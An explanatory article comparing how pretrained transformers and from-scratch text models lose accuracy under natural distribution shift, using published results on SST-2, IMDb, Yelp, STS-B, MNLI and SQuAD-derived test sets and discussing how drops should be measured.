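# Pretrained and from-scratch text models under natural distribution shift

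## The models, the shifts and the measures

Text classification assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative, or spam or not spam. A developer trains a classifier on examples that people have labelled, then tests it on other examples from the same collection. In use, the text usually comes from a different source, so the writers, the product or the year may differ. Natural distribution shift is a difference of this kind between training and test text that arises from the source of the text rather than from an attempt to fool the model.

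A standard example uses film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. SST-2, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of short sentences by professional critics, while IMDb consists of full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on the critics' sentences and tested them on both sets. Accuracy on the critics' sentences is the in-distribution score, accuracy on the viewers' reviews is the shifted score, and the difference between them is the drop. A model that only counts words scored 80.6% in-distribution and 73.9% shifted, a drop of 6.8 points. RoBERTa, a large neural network pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled text, scored 95.6% and 92.8%, a drop of 2.8 points.

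### The models

The word-counter is a bag-of-words model. It represents a text by how many times each word occurs, often with a weighting (tf-idf) that gives common words less influence, and a simple classifier then adds up a learned weight for each word. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" therefore have the same representation. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) notes that such models remain common because they need little computation and scale easily, and that how much discarding word order hurts performance depends on the task. Hendrycks and colleagues ran theirs only on sentiment and sentence similarity because it did so badly on everything else.

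Counting also treats "film" and "movie" as unrelated. Word vectors fix this by giving each word a list of numbers, often 300, which an algorithm learns from raw text so that words with similar surroundings have similar lists. The two best-known sets are word2vec and GloVe. The simplest way to use word vectors is to average those of all the words in a text and pass the average to a small classifier, though this still ignores word order. Words with similar surroundings can also differ in meaning. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, found that the nearest neighbour of "bad" in word2vec was "good", and that after further training on SST-2 it was "terrible".

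Two older kinds of neural network take word order into account. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the words one at a time and updates an internal state at each step, with learned gates that control how much of the old state survives. The final state stands for the whole text. A ConvNet, or convolutional network, slides small filters along the sentence. In Kim's version a filter *w* looks at a window of *h* words and computes

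$$c_i = f(w \cdot x_{i:i+h-1} + b)$$

where *x* holds the vectors of the words in the window, *b* is a constant and *f* is a fixed non-linear function. The network keeps only the largest value that each filter produces anywhere in the sentence. A filter tuned to phrases like "not very good" therefore responds to them wherever they stand. Kim used windows of three, four and five words with 100 filters each, so 300 numbers reached the final classifier.

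A transformer represents each word as a weighted mixture of all the words in the text, and repeats this over many layers. BERT is a transformer pretrained on plain text. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) describes two pretraining tasks that need no human labels, predicting words hidden from the input and predicting whether one sentence follows another. To fine-tune the pretrained network, a developer adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples of the target task. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT pretrained on more data.

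The label "from-scratch" is a little misleading, because most of the LSTMs and ConvNets it describes start from word vectors pretrained on enormous collections of text. Kim's ConvNet scored 86.8% on SST-2 with word2vec vectors trained on 100 billion words of Google News, and 82.7% with random starting vectors. Hendrycks and colleagues count roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in GloVe's training data and roughly 3 billion in BERT's. The from-scratch models lack a pretrained encoder, the part of the network that combines words into a representation of the sentence. Before BERT appeared, Howard and Ruder (2018) pointed out in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* that word vectors fill only a model's first layer and everything above it starts from random weights.

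Their remedy was to pretrain a whole LSTM on 103 million words of Wikipedia and then fine-tune it. On IMDb, with 100 labelled reviews, it matched a from-scratch model trained on ten times as many. When it also had 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained on a hundred times as many. Pretraining can therefore be separated from the transformer architecture, but comparing a GloVe LSTM with BERT changes both at once.

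### The tasks and their scores

Sentiment analysis is the simplest of the tasks. The correct label for "I like this movie" is positive, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) points out that a sound classifier should base that label on "like", not "movie". The measure is accuracy, the percentage of correct labels. Some sentiment datasets use ratings of one to five stars, which makes a given accuracy harder to reach than with two labels.

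In natural language inference (NLI), a model classifies how two sentences relate. The hypothesis "There are some animals outdoors" follows from the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" (entailment), while "Pets are sitting" conflicts with it (contradiction). A hypothesis about puppies chasing a stick near a boy is neutral, because the premise doesn't settle whether it is true. These examples come from Yang and colleagues. The measure is again accuracy.

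In paraphrase identification, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. "The firm sacked its director" means the same as "The company dismissed its director", but not "The director sacked the firm", even though it shares more words with the latter. In semantic similarity, people rate how close two sentences are in meaning, and the model tries to produce similar ratings. The measure is Pearson correlation, which runs from 100 (the model's ratings rise in a straight line with the human ones) through 0 (no linear relation) to −100. Researchers quote it in points, like accuracy, but a point of correlation is not one percent of pairs judged correctly. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, an LSTM with GloVe vectors, trained on one set of image captions, fell from 79.8 to 43.1 on captions of videos, which does not mean that it got 37 more pairs in every hundred wrong.

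In extractive reading comprehension, the model receives a passage and a question and must mark the words in the passage that answer it. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the best-known collection of this kind, includes the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" with a passage stating that precipitation "falls under gravity". The correct answer is "gravity". Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer is the same as a human answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the model marks "under gravity", half of its words are correct (precision 0.5) and it includes the whole correct answer (recall 1). Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67, while its exact match score is zero.

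F1 is also used for classification, where precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct and recall is the share of true cases that it catches. In this setting, the same detector can get a different F1 when the mix of labels in the test set changes. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake news articles and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. If half of the test articles are fake, its F1 is 0.90. If one in ten is fake, half of the articles it flags are genuine and its F1 is 0.64. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake-news collection, resamples the test sets to the same mix of labels. Even after this correction, the pretrained transformer scored well below a linear model on unfamiliar topics.

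### Natural shift and its neighbours

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, divide natural shifts into changes of genre, such as between critics' sentences and viewers' reviews, and changes of sub-population within one genre, such as between reviews of American and Chinese restaurants. Text can also shift over time, and different kinds of shift need not reduce performance equally. In the fake-news audit, the transformer that failed on new topics kept an F1 of 0.99 on articles from a different period. Detectors of AI-written text now face the same problem, because they are trained once and then used on topics and text generators that were not in their training data. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that pooling several training collections did not remove the loss in performance.

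Natural shifts differ from adversarial edits, in which an attacker alters a text so that the model errs while a human reader would not, for example by turning "place" into "plcae" or swapping in synonyms. Hendrycks and colleagues left such edits out because they often have little to do with performance in ordinary use. Li and colleagues identify a third group, test sets that researchers build to make a known shortcut fail, such as non-paraphrases made by scrambling the words of a sentence. These sets don't attack a particular model, but their sentences don't come from ordinary writing either.

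Domain adaptation is a separate problem, in which some text from the new source is available during training, with or without labels. In the tests of natural shift discussed here, the model is trained without any such text. It may also be useful for a classifier to flag text unlike its training data, whatever label it would give. FAR95 and AUROC measure how well the classifier's confidence separates such text from ordinary input.

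### What a drop measures

A drop looks like a measure of how badly the shift hurt the model. It is partly that. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, split the change between an old test set *S* and a new one *S′* into three terms, where *L* is the model's average error and *D* and *D′* are the sources from which the two sets come:

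$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The first bracket is the inflation in scores that builds up when researchers choose models by their results on the same test set for years. The middle one is the effect of changing the source, and the last is the random error from sampling the new test set. Miller and colleagues could estimate the first because they also built a new SQuAD test set from Wikipedia, the original source. On that set, the scores of more than 100 models changed by only 1.5 F1 points on average, and sampling error was even smaller.

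The middle term still combines two effects, because the new text may be unlike the training text or may be harder for any model. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, illustrate this with a model that scores 90 on its own source and 75 on two others. A native model, meaning one trained on the source it is tested on, would score 80 on the second source and 70 on the third. The model therefore drops 15 points on both, but it scores 5 points below the native model on the second source and 5 points above it on the third. Calderon and colleagues call the gap between the native model's score and the shifted model's score the target drop. The ordinary drop equals the target drop plus the difference in score between the two native models, each tested on its own source. In their tests of fine-tuned models on NLI, that difference accounted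 for 83% of the variation in ordinary drops and 6% of the variation in target drops. On sentiment the figures were 34% and 8%, so difficulty explains less of the variation in ordinary drops there.

Swapping the training and test sets shows, with little extra work, how much of a drop in score comes from a harder test set. Hendrycks and colleagues split a reading-comprehension set into questions on CNN articles and questions on Daily Mail articles. A from-scratch model with GloVe vectors, trained on the CNN questions, scored 39.0 exact match on CNN and 29.7 on the Daily Mail. Trained on the Daily Mail questions, it scored 36.9 on CNN and 30.8 on the Daily Mail. The Daily Mail questions are harder. The target drop, which is the loss on a given test set from training on the other source, is only 1.1 points on the Daily Mail and 2.1 on CNN, by subtraction.

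The film reviews show the opposite pattern. The bag-of-words model scores 85.9% on IMDb when trained there and 73.9% when trained on critics' reviews, a target drop of 12.0 points, compared with an ordinary drop of 6.8. RoBERTa's target drop is 1.5 points. By this measure, the ordinary drops understate the pretrained model's advantage. However, the two training sets differ in size as well as style, which also affects the target drop. Calculating it also requires labelled training data from the new source, which a developer facing a real shift seldom has.

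Miller and colleagues built three more test sets by the same procedure, changing only the source of the passages. As the other check, they obtained human scores by answering about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

| Source of passages | Average fall in F1, models | Fall in F1, humans |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Humans lost only 3 points on the Amazon questions, so most of the models' loss looks like a real failure to generalize, not an effect of harder questions. The same people answered every set, whereas human scores from different teams are much harder to compare. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a set of questions on news articles, gives two human F1 figures for SQuAD: 0.905 from SQuAD's makers and 0.807 from the NewsQA team, who used a different method. Human scores also depend on who is answering.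 Rajpurkar and colleagues' crowdworkers reached 86.8 on the SQuAD test set, while Miller and colleagues reached 95.1 on SQuAD after 500 practice questions each.

Even with difficulty out of the way, "more robust" can mean several things. Take two invented models.

| | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Errors per 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 20, then 25 |
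| Model B | 95% | 89% | 6 points | 5, then 11 |

A has the smaller drop, but B scores 14 points higher on the shifted text and is the better choice for it. However, B's errors more than double while A's rise by a quarter, so B's standard score is a worse guide to how it will perform for its users. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a safety classifier for Polish, contains a real example. On a macro-averaged score, in which every label counts equally, a bag-of-words model fell from 0.868 to 0.462, and a fine-tuned Polish transformer, HerBERT, fell from 0.911 to 0.496. The transformer's drop was slightly larger, but it still finished 0.034 ahead. That margin is rough because the two models' decision thresholds came from different validation data.

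A started with 20 errors per 100 and B with only 5, so their drops may not be directly comparable. One alternative is to ask whether a model does better on shifted text than others with the same in-distribution score. This requires a trend line, which is fitted across many models and predicts the shifted score from the in-distribution one.

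## The view that pretraining makes text models robust

Taken at face value, the early comparisons suggest that pretraining makes text models robust, because pretrained models usually lose fewer points than from-scratch models when the source of the text changes. Hendrycks and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in a July 2020 paper. They reported that the declines of pretrained transformers are "substantially smaller" than those of earlier models, but were more cautious overall, calling the transformers "moderately robust".

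Later work often started from this result. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, accepted that pretraining helps on shifted text, then tested the same models on mislabelled training data. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), however, argues that many long-standing robustness problems in language processing remain unresolved.

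Most of the 2020 evidence is in the paper's appendix, which gives each model's scores on each pair of sources. The evidence that pretraining makes text models robust is very strong for some shifts and weak for others.

### How the tests worked

Hendrycks and colleagues compared thirteen models. Eight have no pretrained encoder: a bag-of-words model; six models that combine word2vec or GloVe vectors with a plain average, an LSTM or a ConvNet; and Document QA, a reading-comprehension model that uses GloVe vectors. The other five are the pretrained transformers BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a compact variant of BERT) and DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT).

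Testing a shift requires two sources of text for the same task. For film reviews, the researchers paired two existing datasets, SST-2 and IMDb. For each of the other tasks, they split a single dataset by metadata, such as restaurant type or the newspaper that published an article.

| Data | Task | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | Sentiment, two labels | Critics' sentences; viewers' full reviews |
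| Yelp | Sentiment, two labels | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants |
| Amazon | Star rating, one to five | Five kinds of clothing; music; films |
| STS-B | Sentence similarity | Image captions; video captions; headlines; news sentences |
| ReCoRD | Reading comprehension | CNN articles; Daily Mail articles |
| MNLI | Inference | Telephone calls; letters; face-to-face conversations |

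The researchers trained each model on one source and tuned its settings on held-out text from that source, so the new source could not influence the choice of settings. Their tables give one score for each model and test set, with no indication of how much it would vary if they repeated the training.

On tasks with two sentences, some of the gap could also come from how the models process the sentences, which has nothing to do with pretraining. The from-scratch models encode each sentence separately and then compare the two representations by cosine similarity, a measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. BERT's standard procedure feeds both sentences to the network together, so its layers can match words in one with words in the other.

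### Where pretrained models are far ahead

The most dramatic results are on sentence similarity. Human raters score each pair of sentences from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (equivalent). *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) gives "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" as an example of a 5, and "The woman is playing the violin" and "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar" as an example of a 1. A model that relies on shared words would do badly on the first pair, which has few.

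Hendrycks and colleagues used two sources of captions, Images and MSRvid (which describes videos), and two sources of news text, Headlines and MSRpar. The scores below are Pearson correlations with the human ratings, first on the source the model trained on and then on the other source of the same kind.

| Trained on, then tested on | word2vec LSTM | word2vec ConvNet | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
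| Images, then MSRvid | 75.7 to 38.3 | 81.8 to 62.0 | 91.8 to 89.5 | 94.2 to 94.3 |
| MSRvid, then Images | 85.9 to 45.6 | 85.0 to 54.3 | 92.4 to 85.8 | 94.9 to 90.4 |
| Headlines, then MSRpar | 66.2 to −1.9 | 67.4 to 9.8 | 87.0 to 69.9 | 91.3 to 75.5 |
| MSRpar, then Headlines | 46.7 to 10.3 | 49.8 to 23.7 | 78.8 to 73.0 | 86.8 to 83.9 |

In the first row, the LSTM loses half of its correlation, while RoBERTa loses nothing. Harder video captions alone don't explain the LSTM's loss, because an LSTM trained on them scores 85.9 on them, compared with 38.3 for the one trained on image captions. The LSTM's target drop is therefore 47.6 points, compared with 0.6 for RoBERTa.

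The transformers do less well in the news rows. From Headlines to MSRpar, RoBERTa loses 15.8 points and BERT Large loses 24.7. Part of this reflects a harder test set, since RoBERTa reaches only 86.8 on MSRpar even when trained there, but it still has a target drop of 11.3 points. The bag-of-words model loses 16.7 points, about the same as RoBERTa, but it falls from 26.8 to 10.1, so it was of little use even before the shift.

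The similarity datasets are also very small. Cer and colleagues list 1,500 pairs each for Images, MSRvid and MSRpar, and about 2,500 for headlines, before they are split into training and test sets. An LSTM that starts from random weights has to learn how to combine words from these pairs alone. Howard and Ruder had already found that pretraining can replace many labelled examples, so it isn't surprising that the gap is widest here. It is unclear how much of the gap would remain if the from-scratch models had, say, 50,000 pairs.

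Sentiment analysis provides a test with more data. When trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, the word2vec LSTM fell from 89.9% to 63.7%, while BERT Base fell from 91.8% to 87.6% and RoBERTa from 94.3% to 91.0%. The LSTM is an extreme case, though. On SST-2, the bag-of-words model scored 78.3%, and the best from-scratch model, a ConvNet with word2vec vectors, scored 83.0%. BERT Base therefore led the best from-scratch model by 4.6 points, compared with 23.9 points over the LSTM.

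Even so, the smaller gap is good evidence for the view. The ConvNet and BERT Base scored almost the same on IMDb itself, 91.0% and 91.8%, so the standard test gave little reason to prefer the larger model. But the ConvNet made over a third more errors than BERT Base on the critics' sentences.

Two other teams found a similar pattern in natural language inference. Both trained models on SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs whose premises are image captions, and tested them on MNLI, whose premises come from ten kinds of written and spoken English. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) averages each score over five training runs. ESIM, a from-scratch LSTM model that matches words across the two sentences, fell from 88.3% on SNLI to 60.9% on MNLI. BERT fell from 90.0% to 73.5%, and RoBERTa from 91.2% to 78.8%. ESIM can compare the sentences word by word and had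 over half a million training pairs, so neither the handicap of encoding sentences separately nor a shortage of labels explains its loss.

*Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2018) reports almost the same result for BERT, whose accuracy fell from 90.4% to 75.5%. The simplest LSTM in the paper fell from 86.1% to 55.7%. Part of each fall is due to MNLI being a harder dataset, since the same LSTM reaches only 73.1% when trained on it. The target drop, which compares each model with the same model trained on MNLI, is 17.4 points for the LSTM and 8.5 for BERT. Both are roughly half the original falls, but BERT's is still much smaller.

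They also tested a different kind of pretraining, ELMo, which uses a pretrained LSTM language model to represent each word according to the sentence around it. ESIM with ELMo lost 24.4 points from SNLI to MNLI, compared with 28.8 for ESIM alone. From MNLI to SNLI, ESIM with ELMo lost 11.1 points, the most of the six models, while BERT lost 3.6. Pretraining therefore does not guarantee a small drop.

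### Where the advantage shrinks

The reading comprehension results are less clear evidence for this view than they first appear. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on questions about CNN articles and tested them on questions about Daily Mail articles, Document QA lost 9.3 points of exact match, while RoBERTa went from 71.5 to 72.2. But the Daily Mail questions are harder, so Document QA also scores higher on CNN after training on the Daily Mail.

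Its target drop is only one or two points on either newspaper, and the transformers' drops are similar. BERT Base lost 1.5 points on the Daily Mail and 1.4 on CNN, and BERT Large lost 1.4 and 1.7. RoBERTa lost 0.8 on the Daily Mail and gained 1.5 on CNN. There is hardly any shift here for a model to be robust to. RoBERTa is much better at answering the questions, and unlike the others it does about as well on the harder set as on the easier one, but neither fact is much evidence of how it responds to a change of source. The researchers noted that the scores depend closely on which test set is used and suggested that the two sets differ in difficulty.

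The film reviews are more complicated, because which models are more robust depends on whether we use the ordinary drop or the target drop. Subtracting the published scores gives the following losses in points.

| Model | SST-2 to IMDb: drop | SST-2 to IMDb: target drop | IMDb to SST-2: drop | IMDb to SST-2: target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec LSTM | 9.5 | 11.9 | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| word2vec ConvNet | 4.3 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
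| GloVe ConvNet | 3.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 4.8 |
| BERT Base | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| RoBERTa | 2.8 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

From SST-2 to IMDb, the GloVe ConvNet has a smaller drop than BERT Base, which goes against the claim that pretraining makes text models robust. However, BERT Base has a much smaller target drop. From IMDb to SST-2, BERT Base has a much smaller drop than either ConvNet, but the word2vec ConvNet has the smallest target drop of all, about half of RoBERTa's.

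The reason is that one test set is harder than the other for some models. The ConvNets score about 85% on SST-2 and 91% on IMDb when trained and tested on the same source, probably because a full review contains more clues than a single sentence. Their accuracy drop therefore looks too small when they move from SST-2 to IMDb and too large when they move the other way. BERT Base scores about 92% on both when trained and tested on the same source, so its two measures agree.

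Neither measure shows a consistent advantage for pretraining in both directions, but final accuracy does. BERT Base scores 87.5% and 87.6% on the two shifted sets, while no from-scratch model gets above 82.1% on IMDb or 83.0% on SST-2. Final accuracy is what matters to someone choosing a model, but saying that pretraining raises it is a weaker claim than saying that pretraining reduces the loss under shift.

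On Yelp, pretrained models no longer have smaller performance drops than from-scratch models. The four cuisines give twelve ways to train on one and test on another. In the published table, the average change over all twelve is as follows.

| Model | Average change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Average of GloVe vectors | −3.9 |
| Bag-of-words | −2.5 |
| Average of word2vec vectors | −2.4 |
| GloVe LSTM | −1.3 |
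| RoBERTa | −0.9 |
| BERT Large | −0.9 |
| word2vec ConvNet | −0.9 |
| BERT Base | −0.8 |
| word2vec LSTM | −0.8 |
| GloVe ConvNet | −0.7 |
| DistilBERT | +0.6 |

The models that count or average words lose the most accuracy. Among the rest, the from-scratch networks and the full-size transformers lose almost the same amount. The pretrained models are more accurate on the unfamiliar cuisines, where RoBERTa averages 92.2% and BERT Base 90.5%, compared with 89.4% for the GloVe ConvNet. According to the table's caption, pretrained transformers are typically the most robust, which fits these accuracies better than it fits the drops in accuracy.

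Small differences in this table probably mean little. Nearly every score is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each test set has about 500 reviews. If so, the sampling error on an accuracy of 90% is about 1.3 points, which is larger than most of the average changes.

For inference on MNLI, the published table contains only transformers. Trained on transcribed telephone calls, BERT Base scored 81.4% on telephone calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. RoBERTa scored 89.6%, 90.0% and 89.4%. Both models' scores are stable across the three genres, but without from-scratch models to compare, we cannot tell whether pretraining is responsible.

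*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), which introduced the dataset, fills most of this gap. A model that adds up word vectors, trained on the telephone genre alone, scored 63% on face-to-face conversations, nearly a point better than on telephone calls. Williams, Nangia and Bowman also trained three from-scratch models on five genres together and tested them on those five and on five others. ESIM scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones, an LSTM scored 66.9% on both, and the word-vector model scored 64.8% and 64.5%. Models without pretraining are therefore also stable across these genres, though much less accurate than pretrained ones.

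Williams and colleagues expected the mismatch between genres to become more noticeable as models fit the training genres better. In the telephone tests, RoBERTa was far more accurate than any of their models and still showed almost no mismatch. This counts in favour of pretraining, since a more accurate model had more accuracy to lose.

The size of the drop also depends on which datasets a researcher pairs, even among changes of genre within the same task. Moving between MNLI's genres barely lowers performance, even for a model that sums word vectors, but an LSTM loses 30 points when it moves from SNLI's image captions to MNLI.

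Hendrycks and colleagues tested only one model on Amazon reviews, BERT Base, which they trained to predict star ratings. They sampled 50,000 reviews for each of seven product categories and trained on one category at a time. BERT Base kept its accuracy across closely related categories, such as men's, women's and baby clothing, but did badly when trained on baby clothing and tested on music. They described the shift from baby clothing to music as closer to domain adaptation. But a developer who has no text from the new source would face the same failure, so the result limits how far the robustness extends. Without scores for from-scratch models, we can't tell whether an LSTM would do worse.

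Desai and Durrett found another shift under which pretrained and from-scratch models lost similar amounts of accuracy. They trained models to recognise paraphrases among questions from the website Quora and tested them on pairs of tweets. ESIM and a smaller model, both trained from scratch, lost 3.8 and 2.5 points, while the pretrained BERT and RoBERTa lost 2.6 and 4.4. The pretrained models again scored higher on the shifted data, with 87.6% for BERT and 86.7% for RoBERTa against 84.0% for ESIM.

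In one test, BERT lost nearly all of its advantage. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took models trained on MNLI and tested them on SICK, a collection of about 10,000 sentence pairs generated automatically from captions. BERT fell from 84.0% to 55.0%, a drop 10 points larger than that of the simplest LSTM, which fell from 73.1% to 54.1%.

From a sample of the errors, they suggest that SICK defines contradiction more narrowly than the training data does, closer to strict logical contradiction. If so, the errors may not be a failure to generalize in the usual sense, because a model that had learned the training labels perfectly would still get wrong any pair that the two datasets label differently. Pretraining on unlabelled text cannot teach a model which definition the test set's annotators used.

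The comparisons suggest that pretraining protects most when the shift is large enough to make a from-scratch model fail and the meaning of the labels stays the same. The main examples in the 2020 paper, captions and film reviews, are mostly of this type.

### Why pretrained models might be more robust

Hendrycks and colleagues left the cause for future work but discussed several possible explanations. One is that transformers pretrain on diverse text, so fewer kinds of writing may be new to them. In computer vision, there was already evidence that training on varied images helps with shifted ones. Another is the amount of text, but they considered this explanation incomplete because GloVe's vectors come from far more text than BERT's pretraining, and the GloVe models still did worse.

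They also suggested that self-supervised training, meaning training on label-free tasks such as predicting hidden words, might itself help, citing evidence from image models. Their experiments don't separate the three candidate explanations. They also didn't test a transformer trained from random weights, so it is hard to distinguish the effect of pretraining from that of architecture.

Mishra and colleagues proposed a more specific mechanism, that self-supervised pretraining leaves a model less room to overfit its labelled examples. If so, pretrained models should also be less sensitive to mistakes in the labels. They tested this on ten of the models from the 2020 study by flipping a random 30% of the training labels in sentiment data and leaving the test data unchanged.

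The word2vec LSTM fell from 86.3% to 82.9%, while BERT Base fell from 91.4% to 80.4%, below the LSTM. RoBERTa fell from 94.9% to 88.7%, a larger loss than the LSTM's, but remained the most accurate model. The bag-of-words model did worst, falling from 85.6% to 64.7%, and the two ConvNets lost 17 and 18 points. This differs from natural shift because the text is the same and only the labels are wrong, so these results do not contradict those on shifted text. They make the overfitting explanation less plausible, and they show that "robust" has a narrower meaning in the 2020 paper than the word suggests.

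Hendrycks and colleagues rejected the explanation that pretrained models are more robust because they are "simply more accurate". They called it flawed because earlier work, along with their own, had found that gains in accuracy do not directly reduce the gap between in-distribution and shifted scores. The earlier work consisted of research on images and a study of parsing, *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers* (Fried, Kitaev and Klein, 2019).

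A constituency parser divides a sentence into nested phrases. Fried and colleagues trained parsers on the Wall Street Journal and tested them on other text, including biomedical writing and web pages. Parsers that were more accurate on the newspaper did not have smaller proportional increases in errors on other text. Of four parsers, the least accurate on the newspaper, with an F1 of 90.1, made 128% more errors on web text, while the most accurate, at 93.3, made 164% more. The most accurate parser still did better than the least accurate on every kind of text. So far, this supports rejecting the view that pretraining makes text models robust.

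However, the same study found that adding BERT to one of the parsers reduced errors by a broadly similar proportion across all four kinds of text, with no special benefit on unfamiliar ones. Errors fell by 50% on the Wall Street Journal, 49% on web text, 55% on general prose and 38% on biomedical text. Fried and colleagues cautioned that they fine-tuned BERT on a fairly small amount of newspaper data, which may have reduced its benefit elsewhere.

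A uniform improvement of this kind still produces a smaller drop. Suppose a from-scratch model has an error rate of *e* in-distribution and *e′* on shifted text, and pretraining multiplies both by the same factor *r*. The new drop is

$$re' - re = r(e' - e)$$

so if pretraining halves the errors on both sets, it also halves the drop. In the parsing study, the drop from newspaper to web text went from 12.4 F1 points to 6.4, although the proportion of errors removed was almost identical. A smaller drop can therefore be a by-product of greater accuracy, and the drops in the 2020 tables cannot rule this out on their own.

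The proportion of errors removed is a more demanding test, and on sentiment the result depends on the direction of the shift. From SST-2 to IMDb, replacing the GloVe ConvNet with RoBERTa removes 71% of the in-distribution errors and 62% of the errors on shifted text, so the benefit is slightly smaller on unfamiliar reviews. From IMDb to SST-2, the same replacement removes 37% of the in-distribution errors and 55% of those on shifted text.

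The inference results are stronger. In Desai and Durrett's scores, replacing ESIM with RoBERTa removes 25% of the errors on SNLI, the standard test, and 46% of the errors on MNLI, which contains unfamiliar text. Pretraining therefore seems to help on unfamiliar text in a way that the standard test does not capture. But this assumes that greater accuracy alone would remove the same share of errors on both datasets, and a comparison of two models cannot show whether that is true.

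## The view that shifted scores follow standard scores

A rival reading of the same evidence is that pretrained models do better on shifted text because they do better in general. On this view, a model's score on shifted text follows from its score on the standard test, whatever kind of model it is. Pretraining raises the standard score, and the shifted score rises about as much as it would if anything else had raised the standard score by the same amount.

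To test this view, researchers score many models of different kinds on the same standard set and the same shifted set. If pretrained models score higher on the shifted set than from-scratch models with the same standard score, pretraining adds some robustness beyond what the standard score predicts. If all the models lie on one trend line, their standard scores are enough to explain their shifted scores. Few from-scratch models match the pretrained ones on the standard set, so researchers often have to extend the line beyond the models it was fitted to.

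Most of the evidence comes from reading comprehension, partly because developers who entered SQuAD's public ranking had to upload a working copy of their model. This let other researchers run old models on new questions years later.

### Transfer between existing datasets

The earliest tests used existing datasets. Miller and colleagues report that Yogatama and colleagues (2019) and Talmor and Berant (2019) examined how well models trained on SQuAD transfer to other question-answering datasets.

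For a competition in the same year, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019, *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*) converted 18 datasets into SQuAD's format. Ten teams trained systems on six of the datasets, including SQuAD, and the organisers scored the systems on the other twelve. These included biomedical abstracts, film plots, school textbooks, English exams for Chinese pupils, children's stories and transcribed lectures. The teams could practise on sample questions from six of the twelve, but didn't know which datasets made up the rest.

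The organisers' baseline was BERT, fine-tuned on a mixture of up to 75,000 questions from each training set. Its average F1 on the twelve unfamiliar datasets, calculated by subtraction, was 61.8. Baidu's winning system, which combined two newer pretrained models, XLNet and ERNIE 2.0, averaged 72.5. Baidu's team also tried extra pretraining on science questions and search snippets, and extra training on related tasks such as inference, but left both out of the final system. Apple's team tried enlarging the training data by translating it into another language and back, but dropped this when it didn't help.

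This fits the view that a better model also does better on unfamiliar text, although some of Baidu's gain probably came from combining two models. The competition provides little evidence about pretraining itself, because the other entries also used a pretrained model.

The source of the twelve datasets' difficulty is also unclear. They differ from the training sets in their passages, in who wrote the questions, and in whether the question writers had seen the passage. The conversion may have made some questions harder. For multiple-choice datasets, the organisers kept only the correct answer, and they acknowledged that this could leave a question with more than one correct answer in the passage. Miller and colleagues call such differences confounding factors, and built their own test sets to avoid them.

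### Four new test sets for SQuAD

To build the new Wikipedia set, Miller and colleagues sampled 48 articles from the same list of 10,000 used for SQuAD, in the versions online around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. The passages for the other three sets came from 2015 *New York Times* articles, January 2016 Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The researchers sampled passages to match the lengths of SQuAD's.

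Crowdworkers then wrote questions using SQuAD's original interface and instructions, for the same hourly pay after adjusting for inflation. At least two other workers answered each question. Each set had about 8,000 to 10,000 questions. Miller and colleagues tested 107 models from the SQuAD ranking on these sets, from BiDAF, a 2016 LSTM-based network, to BERT and XLNet.

The new Wikipedia set measures the adaptivity gap, the inflation in scores from years of reusing one test set. If SQuAD scores were inflated, the newest models would keep improving on the old test set while levelling off on the new one. Instead, the scores on the two sets lie almost exactly on a straight line, and the average difference is the 1.5 points already mentioned. Some of that difference may not be inflation, since the researchers' own scores, which serve as the human benchmark, fell by 2.7 points.

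The generalization gap, or sampling error, is also small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 points either way for a typical model on the new Wikipedia set. The distribution gap, which comes from the change of source, must therefore account for nearly all of the average drops on Reddit (14.0 points) and Amazon (17.4 points), and for most of the 3.8-point drop on the *New York Times*.

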